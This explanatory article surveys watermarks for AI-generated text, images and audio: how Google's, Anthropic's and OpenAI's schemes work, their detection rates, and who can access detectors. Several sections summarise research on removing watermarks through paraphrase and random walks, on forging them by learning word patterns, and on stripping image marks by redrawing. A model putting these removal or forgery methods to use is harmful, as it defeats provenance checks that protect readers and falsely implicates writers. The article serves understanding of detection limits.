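All of these schemes work only when the model has a real choice of next word. Entropy measures how much choice it has. An even choice between "overcast" and "grey" has an entropy of 1 bit. After "2 + 2 =", where "4" might have a probability of 99.9%, the entropy is about 0.01 bits, so nearly 90 such tokens would have as much entropy as that one choice of adjective. In a SynthID-Text tournament, "4" would fill almost every slot and win whatever the key was. Anthropic gives another example, the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only right next word is "Mathematica".

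This is why short texts are hard to check. In the green-list example, 64% of 200 tokens were green, and z was 3.96. With the same 64% in a 50-token message, z is only 1.98, a score that about one in 40 unwatermarked messages would reach by chance. The opening text of a romance-baiting scam is often shorter than that. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's own tests detected the company's watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones.

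Opinions differ on how well code can carry a watermark. Anthropic expects code to carry less of a watermark than most prose, because changing a term often breaks a program. It sees room for one mainly in comments and other arbitrary choices. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, treat coding as a particularly hard case and design watermarks for it. Aaronson is more optimistic, noting that programmers can choose variable names and spacing, and can write either a+b or b+a. The two sides may have programs of different lengths in mind, since thousands of lines offer many more such choices than a ten-line function does.

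A model that proofreads a text mostly copies the writer's words, so only its corrections can carry the watermark. Suppose Claude returns 200 tokens after changing ten, and all ten are on a green list. (Claude uses a tournament, but a green list makes the arithmetic easier.) About 95 of the other 190 will be green by chance, for a total of 105 and a z-score of 0.7. Text without a watermark would score at least that high about one time in four.

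A translation by Claude, by contrast, carries a full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that communications teams could put an AI signature on their own press releases by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. The risk is real for translation and heavy editing, but small for corrected commas. A positive result therefore means that Claude probably processed the text at some point. Because each company has its own key, text that tests negative could still have been written by another company's model.

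### OpenAI's entropy budget

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Its main novelty is an explicit limit on how much of the model's randomness the key may use up. Xiang Li, the first author of the technical report, explained the idea in a Chinese newspaper interview, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). Suppose the model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The chance of "warm" averaged over all keys is still 50%, and with any one key the model could still choose either word.

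An even choice has an entropy of 1 bit and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key in Li's example uses about 12% of the randomness. Aaronson's method uses all of it, while textGrain lets engineers set the percentage in advance. The textGrain software sorts the vocabulary into groups, uses the key to give each group a random score, and shifts probability towards high-scoring groups as far as that percentage allows. The detector adds up the scores with much the same formula as Aaronson's.

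Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that the basic form of textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's method after people have heavily edited the text, if the remaining words were fairly predictable. They attribute this to how textGrain divides up the key's random numbers, not to how much randomness it preserves, because they built a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

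### Does the writing get worse?

The technology writer John Gruber responded angrily to Anthropic's announcement. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes his view that no tool should "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to hide clues about where a text came from.

That objection has some merit for green lists, which do change the model's probabilities. Desyatirikov cites studies in which watermarked models did worse on other tasks or followed instructions less reliably. The objection is much weaker for distortion-free schemes. Aaronson replied that there was never an original document for the watermark to spoil, because the model always draws one answer from an enormous number of about equally good ones.

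The guarantee holds only on average over all keys, while a company may use the same key for months. With one key, the same few preceding words may tilt the next choice in the same direction every time. The tilt is unrelated to quality, so it is as likely to favour the better word as the worse one. If it does any harm, it would most likely make many answers more alike, which nobody would notice in a single answer.

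The tests so far agree with the theory. Google served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic's summary of the *Nature* paper. People who compared watermarked and ordinary answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests, and OpenAI found no meaningful loss on benchmarks with its Astra model. The companies ran all these tests themselves, and a thumbs-up is a crude measure of prose, so they could have missed a slight effect on a poem, though they would probably have detected a loss large enough to bother most users.

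### From a shelved project to three deployments

OpenAI could have been the first company to watermark its AI's text. Aaronson recalls that his colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested Aaronson's scheme there, but the company's leaders decided against using it. They worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and leave for a competitor without one. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says the technology had been ready for nearly a year and almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. People often don't follow through on such threats, but a company that moved first would have taken the risk alone. Aaronson had hoped California would remove this problem by requiring every company to watermark text, but the state's law left text out.

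Google has nonetheless watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. It also released the code for SynthID-Text (InfoQ, 2026), so other developers can watermark their models with their own keys. Anthropic and OpenAI followed only in 2026, when EU law began to require providers to mark generated text.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. It has since extended the watermark to older models. Desyatirikov found Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 listed as unmarked on 23 September and as marked by 8 November. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 watermarked text models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes sampling settings such as the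 temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

OpenAI chose a narrower rollout. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". The company said eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex would carry the textGrain watermark in the EU within weeks of the October announcement. ChatGPT text written for a user in Brazil therefore carries no watermark by default, even if the reader is in Berlin. Developers who build OpenAI's models into other products through the API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. A shop that built its sales chatbot Emma on OpenAI's API would have to turn the watermark on, whereas one that used a current Claude model would get it automatically. Either way, Emma's replies might be too short to test.

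### Who can run the detectors

In December 2026, most people who receive a suspicious email cannot check it for any of these three watermarks. Google has heavily restricted access to its text detector, according to Aaronson. His academic colleagues have been begging him for a way to check their students' work, and he sends them to the style classifier Pangram instead.

Anthropic said in August that a detection service would follow soon, and Aaronson expected it to be open to anyone. So far the service is in private preview. Eligible users include regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, along with selected companies that have to check their own Claude output. Parents can't apply. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

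OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. Rijo reports that the company kept the detector off the public web because it might miss watermarks or give false positives. OpenAI has a public checking tool, but its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the tool as covering only images and audio. In mid-November, that page showed no update on text after 5 October.

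Companies also have a technical reason to keep control of their detectors. In all three schemes above, the same secret key creates and detects the watermark, whereas a digital signature can be checked with a separate public key. A company that published its secret key would therefore let anyone forge its watermark. It can instead let people submit texts to a detector it runs, but then they have to trust the company's answer.

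Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a watermark is present. Desyatirikov had Claude models copy a sentence containing a string of digits and then choose one of four words, such as the names of fruits. If the model is watermarked, the digits just before the choice should bias it in a consistent direction. The published version of this test found no such bias in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Experiments on an open model showed one possible reason. If the software treats the user's prompt as text that has already appeared, its rule against marking repeated passages switches the watermark off at the word the test measures.

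A redesigned test did find a shift on Fable, but none on two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. After Anthropic began to watermark the other two models, one of them showed a shift the same size as Fable's, without any refusals. This suggests a watermark, although an open model with no watermark also showed a shift that large.

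## How far can a text watermark be trusted once someone edits or imitates it?

Suppose a university is one of the few organisations with access to OpenAI's detector and runs its students' essays through it. How much the university can trust a result depends on how long the essays are, how much the students changed the model's words, and how many students used ChatGPT.

In October 2026, OpenAI published detection rates for textGrain of about 80% for 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% for 400-token passages. These rates came from unedited psychology texts at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. 樊 reports that in a test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Detection would presumably be lower still for shorter edited passages.

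Even with a good detector, most flagged passages can be false positives if watermarked text is rare. The table shows what would happen if the university tested 1,000 passages using a detector with a 1% false positive rate.

| Watermarked passages in 1,000 | Share detected | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
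| 100 | 17% | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| 10 | 17% | 2 | 10 | 15% |

After heavy editing, the university learns almost nothing about a student from a negative result. In the third row, 83 of the 974 passages that test negative are watermarked. That is 8.5%, compared with 10% of all the passages tested.

A stricter threshold helps a great deal when watermarked text is rare. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90%, the university would get 9 correct alarms and 1 false one even if only 10 passages in 1,000 were watermarked. Current schemes can reach this in the laboratory. Meta's *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) compared several schemes at that false positive rate and detected 81% to 91% of 200-token answers. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports 91% to 95% for 256-token answers.

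These figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Meta reports 89% detection for textGrain at a stricter threshold than the one OpenAI used to get 80%, probably because Meta used a different model and open-ended questions that allowed more choice of words. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI also each found their own scheme at least as good as the rivals they tested. Detection also depends on how a company runs its model. Many companies speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. This reduced detection of SynthID-Text from 89% to 50% in Meta's test.

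### Why a few changed words do so much damage

If the detector uses the three preceding tokens to recalculate each token's number, replacing one token also scrambles the numbers for the next three. A token therefore keeps its signal only if it and the three before it are all unchanged. When 10% of tokens change at random, a token has a 66% chance of keeping its signal (0.9 to the 4th power). When 25% change, the chance falls to 32%.

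This is enough to explain most of the drop that OpenAI measured. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches 92% of texts if their average z-score is about 3.73. Multiplying that score by 66% and 32% gives 2.45 and 1.18. At those scores, the detector would catch 55% and 13% of texts, compared with the 66% and 17% that OpenAI measured. The model is crude, since OpenAI replaced words rather than tokens and may use a different number of preceding tokens.

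Watermarks survive this kind of editing better in long documents. The z-score grows with the square root of the length, so in the same model a text ten times as long, with a quarter of its tokens changed, would be back at 92%. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved more generally that a very long text remains detectable if the language model had a free choice of words and the number of surviving watermarked tokens exceeds roughly the square root of the text's length.

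A full paraphrase changes almost all of the wording, so a longer passage is little easier to detect. For *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) of ETH Zurich took SynthID-Text passages of about 1,000 tokens and ran them through an ordinary paraphrasing model that had no information about the watermark. More than 90% of the attempts produced a good paraphrase that the detector no longer flagged.

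Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, asked whether a watermark would hold up as evidence in a US court. They took three schemes from an open-source toolkit: the green list, a variant with one fixed list, and SynthID-Text. They generated 30 texts with each and paraphrased them many times with a small open-weight model. After they discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning or changed too little, 846 remained. Only 200 of these came from texts in which the detector had found the watermark, and 199 of the 200 lost it.

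That result is weaker than it sounds because the texts were only 50 tokens long and the detectors missed 70% to 83% of them before any editing. The 200 paraphrases therefore come from just 20 original texts. The two list-based detectors also required a z-score of 4, which means 40 green tokens out of 50 if half the vocabulary is green. A court might worry more that the SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%.

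A larger 2025 test by Liang and colleagues, which Tamim and Khan cite, provides better evidence. It covered ten schemes and twelve kinds of attack. Detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT reduced detection to below 30% for every scheme.

In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that the SynthID-Text detector's average over all tournament rounds becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds grows. They also built an attack that they say completely breaks the scheme. The likely reason for the weakness is that after several rounds most of the surviving candidates are the same word, so later rounds add noise but little signal. The proof concerns the plain average, while Jovanović and colleagues used two other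 detectors for the scheme, one that weights the rounds and one that learns from examples.

Jovanović and colleagues, like Tamim and Khan, tested small open models that they had watermarked themselves. The watermarks in Gemini and Claude can differ from these, because Google and Anthropic can choose different numbers of rounds and preceding tokens, and a different detector. The deployed versions may be sturdier, or they may be weaker if the companies use speculative decoding or if their models are more certain of the next word. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the companies' detectors.

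### Forging a watermark

A European Commission study (2026) of ways to mark AI text assesses a mark's resistance to editing separately from how hard it is to learn and forge. These two goals conflict because the simplest forgery is an edit to genuine watermarked text, and a watermark that survives more editing lets a forger change more. For example, someone could change a name in a genuine Claude answer so that a harmless sentence becomes defamatory. The detector would still find the watermark, since one changed word barely lowers the score.

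A forger can also put a watermark on a new text without discovering the key, by learning part of the pattern. With a given key, the same preceding words always favour the same next words. Someone who collects enough watermarked answers can see which words follow which others unusually often, and can then write with a preference for those words.

Jovanović and colleagues tried this forgery method on SynthID-Text. They counted a forgery as a success only if it was well written and the detector, set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, accepted it as watermarked. The method succeeded 4% of the time, or 15% when they collected three times as many watermarked answers, compared with more than 80% against older green-list schemes. The forgeries also contained traces of the imitation that a second detector could recognise given enough text. The researchers did not adapt their method to SynthID-Text,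 so a dedicated attacker might do better.

The number of preceding tokens SynthID-Text uses is much of the reason it is hard to forge and one reason it is easy to remove. Using more tokens gives a forger many more combinations to learn, but it also means each edit disrupts the watermark across more of the text. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) of Meta and the University of Maryland found the same pattern in Meta's own watermark. Attackers who learned from collected answers could forge it on most texts when it used two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% when it used three.

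Forgery harms a company when its watermark appears on text that its model never wrote, such as instructions for a crime. It can also harm writers. Someone could have Claude reword a journalist's article, circulate the new version as the original, and point to the watermark as proof that the journalist used AI. The watermark would be genuine, and the journalist would probably have no access to a detector to contest the claim. The false positive rates above exclude deliberate forgeries, so a positive result is less reliable than the table suggests when someone has a motive to fake one.

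### What a public detector would give away

Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule* that Aaronson, who devised OpenAI's first watermark, said in December 2026 that he was disappointed the public lacked effective detection tools. With a public detector, a journalist could check an article and a parent could check a suspicious email. Xiang Li, first author on the textGrain report, gave 樊 the standard reason for keeping detectors private, which is that an attacker could keep revising a text and rechecking it until the watermark disappeared.

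Milis and colleagues measured how much access to a detector would help attackers, using four watermarks on an open-weight model. Without a detector, rephrasing already removed the watermark from 70% to 95% of texts, depending on the scheme. With a detector that answered only yes or no, rephrasing worked on 81% to 99% of texts, and attackers had to change the text slightly less because they knew when to stop. Forgery still failed about 99% of the time. A detector that gave a score for every token helped attackers far more, letting them remove almost every watermark by rephrasing and forge the weakest scheme's watermark on 79% of texts.

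So a public yes-or-no detector would make removing the watermark only somewhat easier than it already is. But honest readers need to know how strong the evidence is, and a score for the whole text would give attackers almost as much information as scores for each token, since they could change a word and see how the score moved.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise with two keys. The company publishes one key and keeps the other secret, and the software picks one of the two at random for each token. Attackers who use the public detector can see their effect only on the public half of the watermark. If that half becomes much stronger or weaker than the secret half, the company can tell that someone has tampered with the text.

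The compromise protects the company better than it protects readers. When careful forgers swapped individual words, they fooled the public detector on nearly every text and the company's private checks on up to 45%. Readers with only the public detector would believe almost all of these forgeries until the company told them otherwise.

*DHMark* (2026) distinguishes letting anyone detect a watermark from letting anyone verify it. If the public rule for detection also lets people create watermarked text, a positive result does not prove where the text came from. A digital signature would prove it, but changing a single comma would invalidate the signature. Some researchers hide signatures in the model's word choices, but according to Milis and colleagues, no such scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

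### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that no watermark can resist every attack, though a better one might resist all those described so far. It calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the text significantly worse, and it proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

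One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original did. A chatbot can often do this for them, since grading an essay is usually easier than writing one. The other assumption is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good texts.

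To remove the watermark from a school essay on the causes of the First World War, an attacker can use software that changes a phrase at random, keeps the change if the essay would still get the same grade, and repeats this many times. After enough steps of this process, known as a random walk, the essay is close to a random pick from all the essays that deserve that grade, whichever essay the attacker started with. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of texts written without the watermark key, it will flag about 1% of these random picks.

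A student who wants to remove the watermark from an essay needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme. The final essay can make a different argument from the original, since the student only wants the grade. A watermark is possible only when the model has many good texts to choose from, and this also gives the student other good texts to use in place of the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three early schemes. The green-list watermark's average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low for detection even at a false positive rate of 5%, and the other two schemes also fell below the detection threshold. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better.

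The assumption about small changes is the easier one to doubt. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates it as a requirement that the changes can lead from any sufficiently good text to any other without the quality dropping below the required level. This is a demanding condition for a long essay. An essay that blames Germany for the war and one that blames Russia may deserve the same grade, but a version halfway between them would probably contradict itself. The theorem also assumes that the walk reaches a random pick reasonably quickly. But an attacker can stop as soon as the score falls below the detector's threshold, long before the essay has become a random pick.

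The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only certain changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits. Zhang and colleagues consider them useful for keeping AI text out of the training data of new models and for making cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient. Li similarly thinks textGrain mainly catches people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged.

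### Most users are not attackers

Defenders of text watermarks usually argue that few people will try to remove them. Edwards (2026), a law professor, expects in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that they will keep working in everyday consumer and commercial use, because most people do not bother with dubious removal tools. But Edwards also expects unscrupulous users to evade them, and compares the duty to mark AI text with the "hopeless history" of laws that required labels on spam.

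Even people who aren't trying to hide anything shorten, translate and reword what a chatbot gives them. In OpenAI's test, changing one word in ten made the detector miss a third of the texts. So watermarking works best for text that people paste without reading closely, such as mass-produced reviews or a rushed essay.

Removing a watermark from ordinary prose takes little effort. Free chatbots can paraphrase an essay in seconds, and open-weight models can do so without adding a watermark of their own. An attacker who has such a model could also use it to write the essay itself. Removal is riskier for people who need the quality of the best models, because a weaker paraphraser may introduce mistakes into a legal brief or a technical report. Anyone who removes a watermark also risks being caught. Edwards thinks consumer protection authorities and copyright lawyers would treat the use of a removal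 tool as "quite a smoking gun", though other lawyers will cite the same tools to cast doubt on watermark evidence in general.

Watermarks are more informative about a whole account than about a single text. Suppose a platform checks 50 long posts from an account whose owner has edited a quarter of the words in each. At a detection rate of 17%, the detector would flag 8 or 9 of them on average. If the errors are independent, an account with 50 posts written without the watermark key would have less than a 0.2% chance of getting four or more flags. A platform with access to the detector could act on that difference, but someone who receives one message from the account has only one weak test to rely on.

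### Logging what the model wrote

An AI company can recognise its own text without a watermark if it keeps a record of everything its models write. When someone submits a suspicious passage, the company searches the record for a match. Adobe Experience League's *The AI watermark paradox from signal to lineage* lists this method, called logging, among the techniques that providers may use under the EU's AI Act.

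Logging works even where the model had little choice of words, as in computer code. The search can also compare meanings instead of exact words, so swapping synonyms hinders it less. It fails if the user changes the content as thoroughly as the random walk does, and a match on a common phrase is weak evidence because such phrases match thousands of records. Logging is also open to forgery, because someone could put a rival's essay in the log by pasting it into a chatbot and asking for an exact copy. The date of the entry would clear the rival only if they could show that the essay was older.

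The main drawback is the loss of privacy. The company would have to store every answer for as long as anyone might want to check it. Answers usually reveal what the person asked, and some would be about illnesses, debts or divorces. Thieves could steal the log, and courts could demand it. If users could delete their chats from it, cheats would delete theirs. Storing only hashes would protect the content, but a hash no longer matches after the smallest edit. A fingerprint that survives rewording has to preserve some of the meaning, so it reveals something about the text. A watermark avoids most of these problems because the signal is in the text itself. Rijo notes, for example, that OpenAI's detector reports whether it finds a watermark without identifying the user or revealing the conversation.

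The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* suggests letting search engines index records of what free AI models write. Anyone could then look up a suspicious passage without asking the AI company for access to a detector. But employers could also search for a worker's resignation letter, and people who couldn't afford a paid chatbot would have their answers made public.

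## Do watermarks in images, video and sound hold up?

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a text does. A 400-token essay offers 400 places to hide a signal, while a picture of 512 by 512 pixels offers 262,144. Suppose that software uses a secret key to pick half of those pixels, brightens them by one step on a scale of 0 to 255, and darkens the other half by one step, a change nobody would see. A detector with the same key subtracts the total brightness of the other half from that of the first. For an unmarked picture whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 across pixels, the result would be about 0, with a standard deviation of 25,600 (50 times the square root of the number of pixels). The watermark adds 262,144, more than ten standard deviations.

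Even a quarter of the picture would give a z-score of about 5, as long as the detector used the right position for that quarter. But after a slight rotation or an unknown crop, this simple detector would compare the wrong pixels and miss the watermark. Newer systems use neural networks trained to handle such edits.

### How SynthID marks a picture

Unlike SynthID-Text, Google's SynthID for images works on a finished picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes one neural network, the encoder, that adds a faint pattern to the picture and another, the decoder, that scores any picture for the presence of such a pattern.

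During training, the encoder marks a picture, and the software then applies a random edit, such as a crop, compression or added noise, to the marked and unmarked versions. The decoder has to say which version carries the watermark, and its mistakes determine how the software adjusts both networks. Over many rounds, the encoder learns patterns that survive the edits, and the decoder learns to read them. In symbols, training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that

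minimise E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, τ is a random edit, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. An answer of +1 means "watermarked" and −1 means "not watermarked". E is the average over many pictures and edits. The last condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture below a limit ε.

That limit conflicts with most of the designers' other goals, because a stronger pattern would survive more edits and could carry a longer message. SynthID uses the message to record details such as which company's model made the picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits. Both networks also have to be fast, especially the decoder, because platforms may one day scan most of what people upload.

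Gowal and colleagues found that automatic measures of picture quality missed obvious flaws, so they relied on team members, who compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick the marked one. They aimed for a success rate close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Logos, black-and-white photographs and almost uniform images were the hardest to mark invisibly, and the researchers mention leaving some of these unmarked as an option.

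The paper also considers attackers, who mainly want to remove or forge watermarks. Some can only submit pictures and see the results, others can compare the same picture with and without its watermark, and a few might have the networks themselves. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out in bulk. They train the encoder to vary the pattern with the picture, so that nobody can simply copy it from one picture to another. Google can update the decoder at any time, but it can't strengthen the watermark in a picture that is already online.

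The detector decides whether a picture has a watermark by comparing its score with the scores of pictures known to have none. If 4 of 9,999 such pictures score at least as high, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.05%. The detector makes a similar comparison with watermarked pictures, and it can give no result if the two comparisons are inconclusive.

### Watermarks in the starting noise

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from a grid of random numbers, called noise, and clean it up step by step until a picture appears. With the same prompt, different noise gives a different picture. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) explains two schemes that hide a watermark in this noise. Tree-Ring puts a pattern of rings into the noise's frequencies. Gaussian Shading encrypts a message, such as a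 user's ID, and uses the encrypted bits to determine which part of the bell curve each random number comes from. In the simplest case, a 0 gives a negative number and a 1 gives a positive one. Encrypted bits look random to anyone without the key, so the noise still looks ordinary to them.

To check a picture, the company runs the generator in reverse to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern in that noise. It doesn't need the prompt.

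These schemes resemble text watermarks, because the key replaces randomness that the model would have used anyway. The watermark affects the content of the picture, such as which way a cat's tail points, and compressing the file does not change that content. Gaussian Shading can in theory leave quality unchanged, but Gowal and colleagues warn that such schemes may make a model's pictures less varied, and this loss of variety is very hard to test for.

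Google chose the encoder mainly for practical reasons. A noise watermark is specific to one model, so a company with many models would need many detectors. Each check is also slow because it requires running the generator in reverse. An encoder can mark the output of any model, including future ones.

### Who uses SynthID

Google launched SynthID for images in August 2023, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced a version for video the following May. The system marks the frames of a video and the waveform of a sound recording. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* gave an early count of 20 billion marked items. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) put the total by May 2026 at more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news,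 2026) reported that the image and video count passed 180 billion in October. The count grew by more than half a billion a day between May and October. These figures don't show what share of AI pictures carries a watermark.

The largest addition was Google's rival OpenAI, which adopted SynthID for images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API on 19 May 2026 and for supported audio on 31 July. OpenAI already attached signed metadata to its images, but it wanted a signal that would survive screenshots and uploads, which often destroy metadata. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, NVIDIA, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs as partners.

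Since August 2026, Google has let users turn off the visible label on its AI content (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). The invisible watermark stays, but someone who receives a picture without the label needs a detector, or a platform that uses one, to find the watermark.

### What a public checker can tell people

The public has much better access to detectors for media than for text. On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It accepts pictures, video and audio files. According to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, it recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. That list does not include ElevenLabs. Google bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026,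 *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), which makes it harder to use the detector to refine an attack.

OpenAI's checker accepts images, audio and PDFs, and OpenAI says it looks for both SynthID and signed metadata. It can't check videos, as EBU Spotlight notes, and it recognises only OpenAI's output.

SynthID's detector reports whether AI created or edited a file, so a genuine photograph may test positive because someone used an AI tool to remove a lamp post from the background. This weakens Simons's claim that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. Gowal and colleagues list partly AI-made pictures as a problem for future work.

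Second, detectors make mistakes. Two weeks after the public launch, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Some of them might have used an AI editing feature without realising it, but Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that the software was at least partly at fault. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, which Gowal and colleagues used in their tests, a platform that scanned 100 million genuine photographs would wrongly flag 100,000.

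Asking a chatbot to run the check adds another source of error. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini several times about one doctored photograph that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first reported that the picture contained SynthID markers and later that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini kept repeating its result for the first file in a chat when users uploaded new ones. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. In both cases the error may have come from the chatbot rather than the watermark, but a user could not tell which.

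A missing watermark proves little, so OpenAI's checker gives no result either way when it finds nothing. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that watermarks and detectors could leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content that seems genuine.

### Ordinary edits and screenshots

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs with 30 common edits, including rotation, compression, colour filters and text overlays. The table shows the share of watermarked photographs that each detector caught at a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

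| Edits | SynthID-O | Best rival | Weakest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 types, random strength | 99.98% | 91% | 66% |
| All 30 types, maximum strength | 99.7% | 83% | 54% |
| Geometric edits, maximum strength | 99.97% | 76% | 15% |
| Several edits combined, maximum strength | 98% | 56% | 4% |

StegaStamp, the rival that scored worst on geometric edits, detected its watermark in every picture with added noise. So a watermark can look excellent or useless depending on which edits the testers choose. Google chose the edits here, and it had trained its own system to withstand a wide range of edits. The test also used still photographs and the partners' version of SynthID, so the results are weak evidence about video or the version in Google's products.

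Reports from outside Google also describe its SynthID watermark as hard to defeat. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) adds that the watermark does not solve AI misinformation. A French article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, calls SynthID particularly resistant to editing and compression, and blames its limited usefulness partly on platforms whose systems do not work together.

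In July 2026, a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell spread during speculation about his health. Its watermark was still readable after people took screenshots and reposted them on several platforms, and it exposed the hoax, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Whoever made the picture had used a tool that adds a watermark and apparently hadn't removed the watermark.

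### Deliberate removal

Someone can try to remove a watermark by having another AI model redraw the picture. The new version looks nearly the same, but the model tends to drop the watermark's faint pattern because it treats it as noise. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (NeurIPS 2024), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues proved that this works against watermarks that make only small changes to the pixels, and confirmed it on four schemes. Watermarks that alter the content of the picture, such as Tree-Ring, held up better. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID withstand weak, off-the-shelf models of this kind, but that claim doesn't cover strong ones. Redrawing can distort faces and small print, though this may not deter someone spreading a rumour.

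Other attacks target the watermark itself. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes one based on the reasoning that any invisible, robust watermark has to alter how brightness varies across the picture, so an attacker knows where to look. The attack succeeded more than half the time on pictures from several AI models, including pictures marked with SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. It required no prior knowledge of where the pictures came from. The title overstates the result, since an attack that often fails still leaves many pictures marked. But an attacker with a public checker can see which attempts worked and publish only those.

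In April 2026 a developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID using about 200 test images from Gemini and no inside access. The developer said the method could make the watermark harder for detectors to read in some pictures and could also add it to others. techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, a copy of The Verge's report, describes only slight visible changes to a picture after partial removal. Google denied that SynthID was broken. A spokesperson told The Verge it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks", as AI Directory reports. Both statements can be true, because the developer claimed to weaken the watermark only in some pictures.

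### Making a real photograph look fake

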